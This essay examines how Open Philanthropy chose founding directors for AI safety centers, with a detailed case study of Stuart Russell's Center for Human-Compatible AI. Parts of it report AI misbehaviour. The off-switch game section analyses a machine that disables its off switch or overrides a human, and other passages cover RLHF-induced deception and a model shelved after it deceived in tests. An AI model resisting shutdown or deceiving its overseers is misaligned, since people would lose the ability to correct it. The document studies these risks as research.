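# Betting on a founding director: how philanthropists chose leaders for AI safety and AI policy centers

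## Why a funder might back a person and not a proposal

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and AI policy is the study of what governments should do about it. Most research centers in both fields are young. Several exist because a philanthropic funder wanted a new center and chose a particular person to run it. The funder gave the money partly because this first leader, the founding director, agreed to take the job.

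The funder in most of these cases is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership, begun in 2011, between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends well-evidenced programs to help the global poor, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) dated its AI safety funding to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. By late 2026 it reported having given more than $8 billion across all causes, in over 6,000 grants. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in Stanford Social Innovation Review that very few people were thinking deeply about the risks of advanced AI in 2015, so the funder paid for research centers and for programs to train newcomers.

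In a settled field, a foundation can invite proposals, send them to experts and fund the best. AI safety in 2015 had too few experts and competing proposals for this. A funder could still judge a plan as best it could, or it could find someone whose judgment it trusted and leave the plan to them. This choice matters more for a center than for a single study, because the director decides whom to hire and what the staff work on, and the director's contacts largely determine which officials, companies and scholars take notice of its work. A proposal can describe intentions for all of this, but the director makes the decisions after the money arrives.

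### The case for long shots

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy before leaving in 2024, explained the funder's attitude to risk in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*. He compared two hypothetical grants of $1 million. One was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would back work more than 90% likely to fail if the possible gain were large enough.

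He also suspected that much of the best philanthropy is of the second kind, a "hits business" like venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A foundation doesn't answer to voters or shareholders, so it can tolerate failures that a government agency or a company cannot. Philanthropy has had some enormous successes. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which by common estimates saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, funded the early research that led to the contraceptive pill.

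Karnofsky admitted in a footnote that his examples might reflect survivorship bias, since no one has counted the failures alongside the successes. He replied that he had not drawn them from a huge pool, because even before their famous gifts these donors would probably have appeared on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. This helps a little by limiting the number of donors, but it doesn't limit the number of grants each donor made, and a portfolio's return depends on the grants.

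Several habits of careful grantmaking get in the way when a funder is aiming for hits. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence or a high chance of success, defer to expert opinion, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Karnofsky also wanted few people making the decisions, because he thought a large group with different views tends to compromise on something defensible and seldom on something extraordinary. This reasoning led him to the principle that matters most for founding directors, which was to "support strong leadership with no strings (or minimal strings) attached" where possible, rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out a plan that appeals to the funder. This moves decisions to the people who know the situation best.

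The principle combines two separate decisions. A funder has to decide whether to select on the leader or the plan, and then how much freedom to give. It could pick a leader and still control the budget line by line, or pick a plan and let whoever runs it do as they like. The comparison is also a bit loaded, since hardly anyone argues for backing unremarkable people. A harder case would be choosing between a brilliant leader with a vague plan and a merely competent one with a good plan.

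### Projects, people and processes

A year later Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, asked how a few donors can find many grants they understand well enough to approve. His example is a grant for research into new malaria treatments.

In project-based giving, a program officer (the staff member who looks for grants to make in a field) finds a promising piece of research and explains to the donor or the board how it will work. The donor judges the research. In people-based giving, the program officer proposes the grant and the donor approves it out of trust in the officer, without knowing the details. In process-based giving, the donor invites proposals, a panel of reviewers scores each one on several criteria, and a formula fixed in advance turns the scores into decisions. The US National Institutes of Health often works this way.

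Karnofsky thought that project-based giving wastes expertise. The donor usually knows less than the program officer, who knows less than the applicant, so officers tend to choose grants they can easily justify over the ones they think best. Fixed criteria and many reviewers guard against unfairness, which suits a government agency. But applicants learn to write for the criteria, and averaging the scores works against unusual ideas that one reviewer loves. He considered the people-based approach ideal for hits-based giving.

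He knew of no quick and reliable way to evaluate people, and Open Philanthropy's own recruiting had left him feeling that the only good way was to work with someone for an extended period. In a podcast interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he called job interviews "incredibly unreliable" and described the trial assignments that Open Philanthropy gave to applicants. A funder can set a trial task for a job applicant, but it can hardly set one for a tenured professor or a senior official whom it hopes to persuade to found a center. Later grants can serve as a trial, but the funder has to make the first grant, which creates the center, before any such trial.

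He also worried that deference leaves room for arbitrary decisions, such as ones based on relationships rather than merit. He saw a conflict, too, between trusting impressive people and working on neglected causes. A funder that simply looks for the most impressive people will find those who have already succeeded, mostly in popular fields, and by deferring to them it will end up funding those fields. This is a serious problem in a field as new as AI safety. By 2015 almost nobody had become well known for work on it, so the impressive candidates had built their reputations in other fields, and the funder had to guess whether they would focus on the new one.

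Karnofsky's remedy was a kind of spot check called the 50/40/10 rule. He and Tuna, who at that time approved every grant, wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of a program officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they only needed to see how someone with more context might be excited. On the remaining 10%, they would defer entirely, even if they saw no case for the grant, as long as the possible harm was manageable. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he added that the half was measured in dollars. He also said that for a grant in the last 10%, the officer sent a short email, and the grant went through after 24 hours unless the approvers saw a serious problem.

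The rule applies to the funder's own staff, but Karnofsky wrote that similar principles hold for grantees. This is why a funder that is betting on people still asks them for an outline of their projects. It uses the outline to judge whether the person shares its goals, and whether its money will let them do much more than they could have done anyway. Once satisfied on both counts, Open Philanthropy tended to give without restrictions, "in case plans change". The outline is mostly evidence about the person who wrote it, so a would-be director who cannot say what the first two years' money is for gives the funder a reason to look elsewhere.

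### The missing premise

A funder can take long shots without backing a person over a proposal. One who likes a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths can fund a fixed plan with those odds, under a contract that forbids any departure from it. Ten such plans would prevent an expected total of 5,000 deaths and, if their outcomes are independent, have about a 65% chance of at least one success. McCormick's gift was arguably a large risk on a fairly definite project of this kind. As Wiblin and Harris tell the story, the activist Margaret Sanger had the idea for the pill and the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus had the research team, but they could not proceed without $40,000.

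The argument from risk supports backing a person rather than a proposal only if the leader knows things that the funder does not and the best plan changes after the grant. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on these two conditions.

Suppose a center starts out with plan A, which is worth 500, like Karnofsky's long shot (a 10% chance of 5,000). If circumstances change, A's chance of success drops to 2% and it is worth only 100. Plan B is the reverse: worth 100 if things stay as they are and 500 if they change. Call the probability of change *p*. A grant tied to plan A is then worth

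500(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 500 − 400*p*.

With flexible money the director chooses between the plans after seeing how things have gone, and picks the right one with probability *q*. That grant is worth

500*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 + 400*q*.

The flexible grant is worth more than the tied grant when *q* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when the director is more likely to be right than the original plan is to stay right. If the chance of change is 50%, the tied grant is worth 300, and the flexible grant is worth 420 with a director who is right 80% of the time. If the chance of change is 10%, the flexible grant is still worth 420 with the same director, but the tied grant is worth 460.

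These figures would be the same if the long shots were sure things, with the right plan preventing exactly 500 deaths and the wrong one exactly 100. The argument for flexibility therefore doesn't depend on high variance. High variance and flexibility go together only because long shots tend to be in young fields, where plans go out of date quickly and funders know least.

A director who has learned nothing new can always stay with plan A, so freedom alone does little harm. The funder loses when the director is wrong without knowing it, or wants something different from what the funder wants. Suppose the director who is right 80% of the time spends part of the grant on personal interests that are worth nothing to the funder. With an even chance of change, that part can reach two sevenths of the grant, or about 29%, before a tied grant does as well. With a 10% chance of change, the tied grant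 does at least as well even if the director spends nothing on those interests.

Economists have studied the general form of this trade. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared a principal who hands a decision to a better-informed agent with one who keeps the decision and listens to the agent's account. Handing it over is better as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. It may seem that listening should give the principal the same information at no risk. But an agent who has to persuade has a reason to shade the truth, the principal has a reason to discount what the agent says, and information goes missing on the way. (Karnofsky's program officers, putting forward the grants they could most easily defend, are a mild example.)

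Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Open Philanthropy kept a veto through the two signatures, though it nearly gave it up for the last tenth of each portfolio. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* argues that giving an agent more real power over decisions increases the agent's initiative but reduces the principal's control. The effect on initiative may matter more for founding directors, because someone with a secure post and other offers is unlikely to give up much of either to carry out a funder's plan.

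The argument for backing a person assumes that the plan will change and that the person knows more than the funder. The first assumption almost certainly held for AI safety in 2015, when so few people worked on the subject that any agenda was preliminary. The second is less clear. Open Philanthropy's staff had thought about the risks a great deal, and an eminent computer scientist could know far more than they did about AI without knowing better which safety problems mattered. The case for deferring to the director looks strongest on hiring and on how to get things done inside a university or a government, and weaker on the research agenda.

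### The same doctrine under the new name

When the funder became Coefficient Giving, it rewrote the 2016 essay. The new *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the two imaginary grants, the Rockefeller and McCormick stories and the distaste for consensus, but its advice on people is different. In 2016 Karnofsky asked for strong leadership but said little about how to recognize it. Coefficient Giving looks for individuals and teams with strong track records. It lists the link between past performance and future results among its most consistent findings, but gives no figures. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs (results an outsider can make out), and its staff turn down projects when they are not sure what success would look like. The new essay drops the recommendation to attach no strings, although the funder does mention multi-year grants and sometimes offers grantees more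 than they asked for.

Coefficient Giving is also more cautious about uncertainty. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favor lower-risk work in some cases, even when a riskier option looks better on paper. Staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track the forecasts. The funder also names some disappointments: its gene-drive research against malaria has not yet saved lives, and after COVID-19 most of the pandemic preparedness spending that its grantees argued for was never authorized. Berger described in Stanford Social Innovation Review how he once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but later concluded that good ones can fall anywhere in between.

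Applied strictly, the newer criteria would make it harder to found a center on one person's promise. Even a founding director with an excellent record has not yet run the new center, and if part of the center's job is to work out what its field should study, nobody can list its outputs in advance with much confidence. Relying on track records also brings back the worry about popular fields, since those fields are where people build up records. The first success that Coefficient Giving describes is its support, from 2017, for David Baker's protein design laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker was already a leader in the field, but other funders would not sustain his plan to bring in machine learning, which was then unproven for protein design, so the grant was a bet on both a person and a project. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The other two successes it describes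 at length are in housing reform and farm animal welfare, so none of the three is an AI safety center.

### Friends and echo chambers

A funder trusts people it knows, and the people it knows best tend to agree with it. Karnofsky raised this objection against himself in 2016. Open Philanthropy had deliberately hired specialists with strong connections in their fields, so its program officers were sometimes friends with the people best suited to advise them or receive their grants. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. He had many friends in it and shared a house with some of them. He conceded that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, and that in such cases there was "a greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity.

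He based his reply on the reasoning about hits. If a very few projects account for most of the good, a rule that excludes friends' ideas may exclude one of those projects and lose an enormous amount of good. Open Philanthropy therefore relied on milder safeguards. It asked staff to tell decision-makers about their connections, seek out the best counter-arguments, and understand the main issues for themselves where practical. Staff were also asked to consider how their relationships might be distorting their view and to get input from colleagues without those ties.

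This is a fair answer to the rule Karnofsky had in mind, under which friends could neither advise him nor seek money. It does not address a weaker rule that would let friends apply and advise but leave the final decision to someone without close ties. It also assumes that the funder's circle has more than its share of the best ideas, which people inside an echo chamber would believe too. All five safeguards operate inside the organization, so outsiders have to take them on trust, especially since August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with. Coefficient Giving left the subject out of the newer version of the essay.

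Grant money distorts the network from the other side. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris the old joke that a philanthropist never again tells a bad joke, because everybody laughs. People who hope for a grant keep their criticism to themselves. And yet he wanted program officers to lean heavily on their networks, dinners included, because the most valuable information, such as who in a field is good and who is not, is what people tell only to those they trust. When Robert Wiblin asked whether friendship with grantees gets in the way of holding them to account, Karnofsky called it "a huge tension" and wished he had more to say about what to do. (Wiblin had told listeners at the start that Good Ventures was the largest funder of his own organization, 80,000 Hours.)

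In a field with a few dozen serious people, most of whom know each other, a funder can get an independent opinion of a candidate only if the candidate has a reputation outside it, most obviously in a university or government.

### The senior academic and the policy entrepreneur

A senior academic has standing from research and a university post, and usually keeps the post while leading the center. This solves a problem for a funder that wants to build a field. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that professors seldom move into a new topic because they already have a specialty, and students stay away because the topic has no professors. Philanthropists have solved this problem before by paying for professors, students and conferences together, as they did in geriatrics.

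He drew a warning from the same history, which his colleague Luke Muehlhauser had studied. Promoters of nanotechnology generated publicity without building strong connections to scientists, who decide who gets tenure, and so made the topic almost impossible to work on in a university. He believed the same had happened with cryonics. Having a respected professor lead a center offers some protection against this, and the leading example in AI safety is Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

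The term "policy entrepreneur" comes from political science. John Kingdon, who popularized it in 1984, saw the defining trait of such people as their "willingness to invest their resources", quoted in Mintrom's *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* They invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of changing policy. Kingdon wrote that they could be inside or outside government, in elected posts, interest groups or research organizations.

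Policy entrepreneurs get their opportunity when three usually separate streams meet: officials recognize a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favorable. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes these "policy windows" as brief. A crisis can open one, and so can a policy entrepreneur who works across the streams. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is closer to this type.

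The argument for flexible money is stronger for a policy entrepreneur than for an academic. Nobody can predict when a policy window will open, so the plan in a grant proposal will probably need to change, and the knowledge that matters, such as which official is worried or which committee has started drafting, belongs to people with the right contacts. This reliance on contacts also makes a policy entrepreneur harder to evaluate. Anyone can read a scholar's papers, but a funder who wants to know how good someone's advice to officials has been must ask the officials or their friends.

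The types overlap. Signé counts analysts, academics and researchers as "hidden" policy entrepreneurs and lobbyists and advocates as visible ones, and Mintrom notes that a policy entrepreneur can gain credibility from expertise as well as from a position in or around government. A professor who spends half the week briefing legislators belongs to both groups. Mintrom also insists that no policy entrepreneur works alone. Studies often follow one person, he writes, but that person's collaboration with others is always fundamental to explaining what happened. The same must be true of a center, where the director's first hires may affect the results as much as the director does.

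## Stuart Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, works on technical AI safety. It opened in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science who still directs it. Russell is best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to CHAI's online directory, *Our People*.

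### The August 2016 decision

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to UC Berkeley to launch the center. It had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work. It made AI risk a major priority for 2016, and the talks turned to a new academic center at Berkeley. In its published account, Open Philanthropy mentions no call for proposals and no other candidate. It seems to have been choosing between a center under Russell and no center for the time being.

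Much of Open Philanthropy's reasoning applied to academic centers in general. It had been studying how new fields get started, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included funding new centers. It expected this one to help curious researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and to let those already committed spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would give AI safety a secure place in mainstream AI research.

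Open Philanthropy said little about Russell himself. It wrote that he seemed more focused on the risks it cared about "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware", and that he was a good communicator with a good reputation in the field. Few people in 2016 were both senior and focused on these risks. Some independent researchers had focused on them for years but could not admit doctoral students, and many professors who could admit students worked on other things. The judgment was also partly circular, since "focused" meant focused on the risks that most worried Open Philanthropy. Russell's standing came from outside the funder's circle, but it chose him partly because he agreed with it.

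Russell brought seven colleagues with him as co-investigators and collaborators. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. A funder would have struggled to recruit them one at a time. But all seven had their own research programs, so being listed did not guarantee that they would have time for the center.

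Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Spread evenly, the grant came to about $1.1 million a year. He also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology; $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. Most of that money already had a use or soon would. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those awards was strong and the decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy did not wait for it.

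The funder argued that its grant would change the outcome because it knew of nobody else likely to give substantial money soon, and it understood that Russell would not announce a center without such money. It also thought long-term support would help him recruit.

Open Philanthropy set loose terms, listing research topics that the center "may focus on", among them learning human values from text and video, and the structure of human value systems. This is close to people-based giving, but through a university. The funder was judging Russell on more than promise. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes him as saying that work already funded by the Future of Life Institute was producing "surprising new ideas" about what safe AI systems might look like. The institute's smaller grant had served as a kind of trial before Open Philanthropy committed to funding a center.

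### A forecast without a published score

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with numerical forecasts so that it could later check its own judgment. For this grant, it recorded a 50% chance that two years later the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisers.

The funder did not add a result to the grant page, and the public evidence doesn't quite settle it. Reputation was the easier half, and the center probably passed, because the director was already eminent and one favorable adviser was enough. The center may well have missed the spending level. To reach it by August 2018, the center needed about $900,000 a year on top of an even share of the grant, or it had to spend the grant ahead of schedule. The Leverhulme money supplied about $150,000 a year.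 A large National Science Foundation award would have covered the difference, but *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) described gifts from organizations and individuals as the center's primary support, which suggests that no such award came.

Readers would learn little about the forecaster from a score in any case. Under the usual Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. It takes a large batch of such forecasts to show whether someone is well calibrated. This forecast also didn't cover research results or the number of people trained, although training was one of the main reasons for the grant.

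### How Russell's idea became the agenda

The idea behind the center's research predates the center. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, traces it to Paris in 2014, where Russell was on sabbatical and had joined a choir. He was riding the Metro to a rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that AI should support human experiences like this one. On this view, designers should build systems that work with people whose goals are complex and changing, rather than give a machine an objective and step back.

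Russell wants to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which an engineer specifies an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess, but in an open-ended setting nobody can write down every goal and exception with the right weights. Quanta Magazine (2020) reported Russell's view that a sufficiently capable machine will pursue the flawed objective ruthlessly and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. His everyday example is social media recommendation systems, which have the fixed objective of maximizing engagement and which he blames for pushing users toward extremes.

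His alternative rests on three principles, which Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, took over from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

An assistance game turns these principles into mathematics. It has two players, a human and a machine, who receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *h*, the machine's action *m*, and a quantity *θ* that stands for the human's preferences. The human knows *θ*. The machine starts with only a probability for each possible value and revises those probabilities as it watches what the human does. Both players try to maximize the expected total

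E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ) ],

where *R* is the payoff at each step *t* and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives later payoffs less weight. The machine is working for a reward that it cannot see directly.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a Berkeley doctoral student, and his advisers Abbeel, Dragan and Russell formalized the problem in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns how to earn a reward, while in the inverse version it watches someone act and infers what reward they are after. The cooperative version adds that the person knows the machine is learning and can help. Suppose someone books one trip and a machine will book her next ten. If she cares mostly about price, she might pick the cheapest ticket despite its two awkward stops. That makes her first trip a little worse, but it teaches the machine more than a cheap and convenient flight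 would, so the next ten are better.

Early solutions assumed that the human was perfectly rational and that the two players could coordinate in advance. Jaime Fernández Fisac, another doctoral student, and his colleagues replaced these assumptions with models from cognitive science, in which the person tries to be instructive and the machine allows for human error while knowing that it is being taught. (Their results suggested that such robots were more competent collaborators, as CHAI tells it.)

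The research agenda came from the director, and the center developed it. Russell had the idea two years before the grant, and he and his students published the first formal version the year the center launched. Open Philanthropy's list of possible topics followed the same line of research.

### The off-switch game

The best-known result from this work concerns a machine that can disable its own off switch. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers had a first version of the paper by November 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

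Suppose a machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human, and only the human knows which. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is half of 10 minus half of 20, or −5. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves the off switch alone, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is half of 10 plus half of 0, or +5. Deferring is the best option, so the machine has a reason to keep its off switch working without being ordered to.

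In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, deferring to a fully informed human has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is at least as high as the expected value of acting, E[*U*], or of switching off, 0. It is higher than both whenever the machine assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to it being negative. The incentive to defer comes entirely from the machine's uncertainty about *U*, so it shrinks as the machine becomes more certain.

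It also depends on the human's judgment. In the following figures, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, but the machine's confidence that the action is good varies. In the last column, the human sometimes makes mistakes and is as likely to misjudge a good action as a bad one.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who is always right | How often the human must be right for deferring to be best |
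|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | +5 | more than 67% |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | more than 82% |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | more than 98% |

A machine that is 99% confident will override a person who is right 95% of the time. If its confidence is justified, the person is better off on average. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine is confident and wrong, which is where the argument gives the least protection. If none of the machine's initial hypotheses about human preferences is close to the truth, it can become very sure of a false one. The center is suitably careful in its claims. Russell wrote in 2022 that machines built on these principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions", and his group had gone on to study partial obedience and people who are unsure of their own preferences.

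### Critics and defenders of the agenda

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who interned at the center and was a research fellow there in 2022 and 2023, reviewed *Human Compatible* on his site, TurnTrout. He later added a warning to the review, saying that he had treated reward functions as if they specified a machine's goals, which he now considers a misconception. A reward signal adjusts a network during training, or as he puts it, "chisels circuits into the AI", and the finished system need not have reward as its goal. Turner was correcting his own post, but the point is also a problem for Russell's argument. Russell's warning about badly specified objectives and his remedy of an uncertain objective both assume that engineers can decide what a machine's objective is. An assistance game describes how an ideal assistant would behave, but not how to train a large neural network to behave that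 way.

Another objection is that humanity has no single set of preferences to learn. In an exchange with Russell published as *Human-Compatible AI*, Noema argued that aligning AI with universal values must mean recognizing plural and conflicting ones. Russell didn't disagree, but he thought the problem was far from impossible and gave the simple example of a machine that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. He also said a machine could settle most moral dilemmas the wrong way without catastrophe, since the survival of humanity isn't a dilemma. This is a good reply if the goal is to prevent extinction, but a weaker one if the goal is more ambitious, to realize human preferences, because someone still has to decide how to compare one person's utility with another's. The center has worked on parts of this problem and has extended the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining individual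 preferences to cover people with different beliefs.

Defenders can point to how widely the framework applies. Russell reported a formal demonstration that it covers many settings studied by other safety groups. It has also helped with methods that companies use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training favors the higher-rated ones. Scott Emmons, who did his doctorate under Russell, helped work out how this method can lead to deception when the AI observes more than its raters do. This is an assistance problem in which the human lacks some of the information, and the theory clearly explains what goes wrong.

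The center's declared aim, however, was to reorient all AI research toward provably beneficial systems, and that has not happened. The leading systems of 2026 are large trained networks that their makers only partly understand. Russell (2023) argued in *Progress Report* that this made provable safety more urgent, and cited the center's discovery that a silly strategy, which no human player would fall for, beat superhuman Go programs. The example is convincing evidence that strong average performance can hide bad failures, but weaker evidence that anyone can build a competitive system that is provably safe.

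Russell's own views have changed little. When OpenAI shelved a model that had shown deception in tests, he told The Information, "I think it's about time" (*Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, October 2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gave a fuller account of the interview in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("It is impossible to fully align AI with human interests," 2026). In it, Russell said he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it led people to think the solution was a machine that knew exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. This position is consistent with assistance games, in which the machine stays uncertain about what humans want, but "value alignment" was the first topic on the 2016 grant's list.

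### The students

Russell told Conn in 2016 that he hoped to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs and start training the researchers who would carry the work forward. Training researchers is the part of the plan with the clearest results. Of the people in CHAI's directory, Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Fisac at Princeton and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford. Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Emmons went to Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer joined a safety team at OpenAI. Others went into nonprofits. Adam Gleave founded the safety research organization FAR AI, Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Lawrence Chan went to METR, which tests what AI models can do.

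The center can't take credit for all of these careers. Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell and Shah had started their doctorates before it existed, and some later arrivals came because they already cared about AI safety. Steven Wang, a research engineer, had become interested through an 80,000 Hours career guide, for example. Shah's case fits the funder's theory better. He began his doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. After becoming convinced that safety mattered, he needed a group to move to, and he joined the center at Berkeley in his fourth year.

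Former students have also begun to train their own students. Julian Yocum worked under Hadfield-Menell at MIT before starting a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024. Erdem Bıyık earned his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford, was a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, and became a professor at the University of Southern California. Paria Rashidinejad, who did her doctorate and a fellowship at the center, works on AI safety with two colleagues at the same university (Tang, 2026). A funder is unlikely to get this kind of growth from an organization that does not award degrees.

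Training PhD students is slow, though. Dennis started his doctorate in 2016 and finished in 2023, Gleave took from 2017 to 2023, and Toyer from 2018 to 2024. So most of the first students to arrive after the launch finished around the time ChatGPT came out, or later. The center reported four new PhDs in the year to April 2023.

Publications are harder to interpret. Russell counted 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, but the center's lists include wider work by its faculty and affiliates, including general robotics and machine learning. They also include work by students whose interests differed from Russell's, even though his agenda defined the center in public. One such paper, Hendrycks's *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced a widely used test of language models.

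### The book and the public role

Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), it mattered partly because its existence was "a crystallized proof" that leading scientists now considered AI safety a fit subject for a book. Russell also put his new model into a revised edition of the textbook, where students learn it as ordinary course material. Hardly anyone else in AI safety could have done that. The center sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences because it did not want the ideas to stay within what it called a "small and cloistered" safety community.

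Russell's audience kept growing. In late 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, which the center estimated reached tens of millions of people. He gave 29 invited talks in the 18 months to the end of that year. After ChatGPT's release, Russell and his staff reported "hundreds" of talks and media appearances in a single year. The same progress report lists 13 articles and papers with his name on them and a partial list of 37 media items.

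Governments also sought Russell's advice in the first five months of 2023. He attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street on AI's risks and opportunities, advised the British Foreign Office on existential risk, met a member of Congress and the staff of three US senators, and spoke with European officials negotiating the EU's AI Act. The center's own assessment, written while those negotiations were still going on, was that his involvement had been "instrumental" in moving recommendation systems into the Act's high-risk category. By then Russell was spending a good part of his time as a policy entrepreneur, relying on his authority as a professor because he held no government post.

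### Money and leadership, 2019 to 2026

Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years in 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years to expand the center's research and training. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the rate of the first grant but a third of the $7 million Russell had once thought the center could use.

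The three grants total about $17.7 million. The EA Forum entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total at just over $17.1 million in June 2022. Open Philanthropy updated the renewal figure in April 2024, so the renewal was probably about $600,000 smaller at first. The same entry lists much smaller amounts from other donors, including almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

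Open Philanthropy also supported the center indirectly. It recommended $500,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit, for stipends, software and computing for the center's interns. The nonprofit also employs Russell's assistant. Working with an outside nonprofit can let a university center get some things done without putting every expense through the university.

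Russell is the faculty director, and the progress reports carry his name and the staff's. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, has a doctorate in computer vision from Harvard. He founded a company that made assistive technology for people with low vision, and worked at Amazon after it bought the company. The titles suggest that Russell sets the scientific direction and Nitzberg manages the organization, but Nitzberg also supervises work on tracking AI policy and wrote an article on AI regulation with Russell and the policy fellow Brian Judge. He also handles outreach for the larger Berkeley AI Research Lab, which includes the center. *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, lists Dragan and Abbeel alongside Russell as leaders of the center.

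In April 2022 the center had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, roughly 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. Its 2026 directory still lists six of the seven original collaborators (all but Halpern) and about 20 doctoral students, but some entries are years out of date, so the true numbers may be lower. Griffiths and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who joined after the launch, have moved to Princeton. Newer Berkeley members include Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who apply machine learning to health and social questions. The core group looks about the same size as in 2022, or slightly smaller.

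The center's annual workshop has grown from over 150 people online in 2021 to over 200 in person in 2024. For the 2026 workshop, CHAI invited about 250 people to a conference ground on the California coast in June (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). The agenda has also widened. The call for posters lists 15 topics, including the safety of large language models, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network), AI governance and formal verification. "Provably beneficial AI" is still listed first, while assistance games share a topic with human-AI collaboration.

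### What tenure brought and what it cost

Russell's legitimacy is the hardest benefit to credit to the grant. He was a famous computer scientist who was already speaking publicly about AI risk before Open Philanthropy funded him, and he might well have written the book and given the lectures without a center. The grant more plausibly added the doctoral places, the postdocs, the workshops and a group that a student like Shah could join. Russell's reputation made these more valuable, because a doctorate in AI safety under the author of the standard textbook looked like a sensible career move even while the subject still seemed odd.

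Russell divided his time, but Open Philanthropy had listed communication among its reasons for backing him, so his interviews were part of what it was funding. He also kept his professorship, campaigned against autonomous weapons, and from 2022 directed Berkeley's new Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. An executive director can take over managing a center, but not working through a proof with a student. Nobody outside the center can say how much supervision or research Russell's other commitments displaced.

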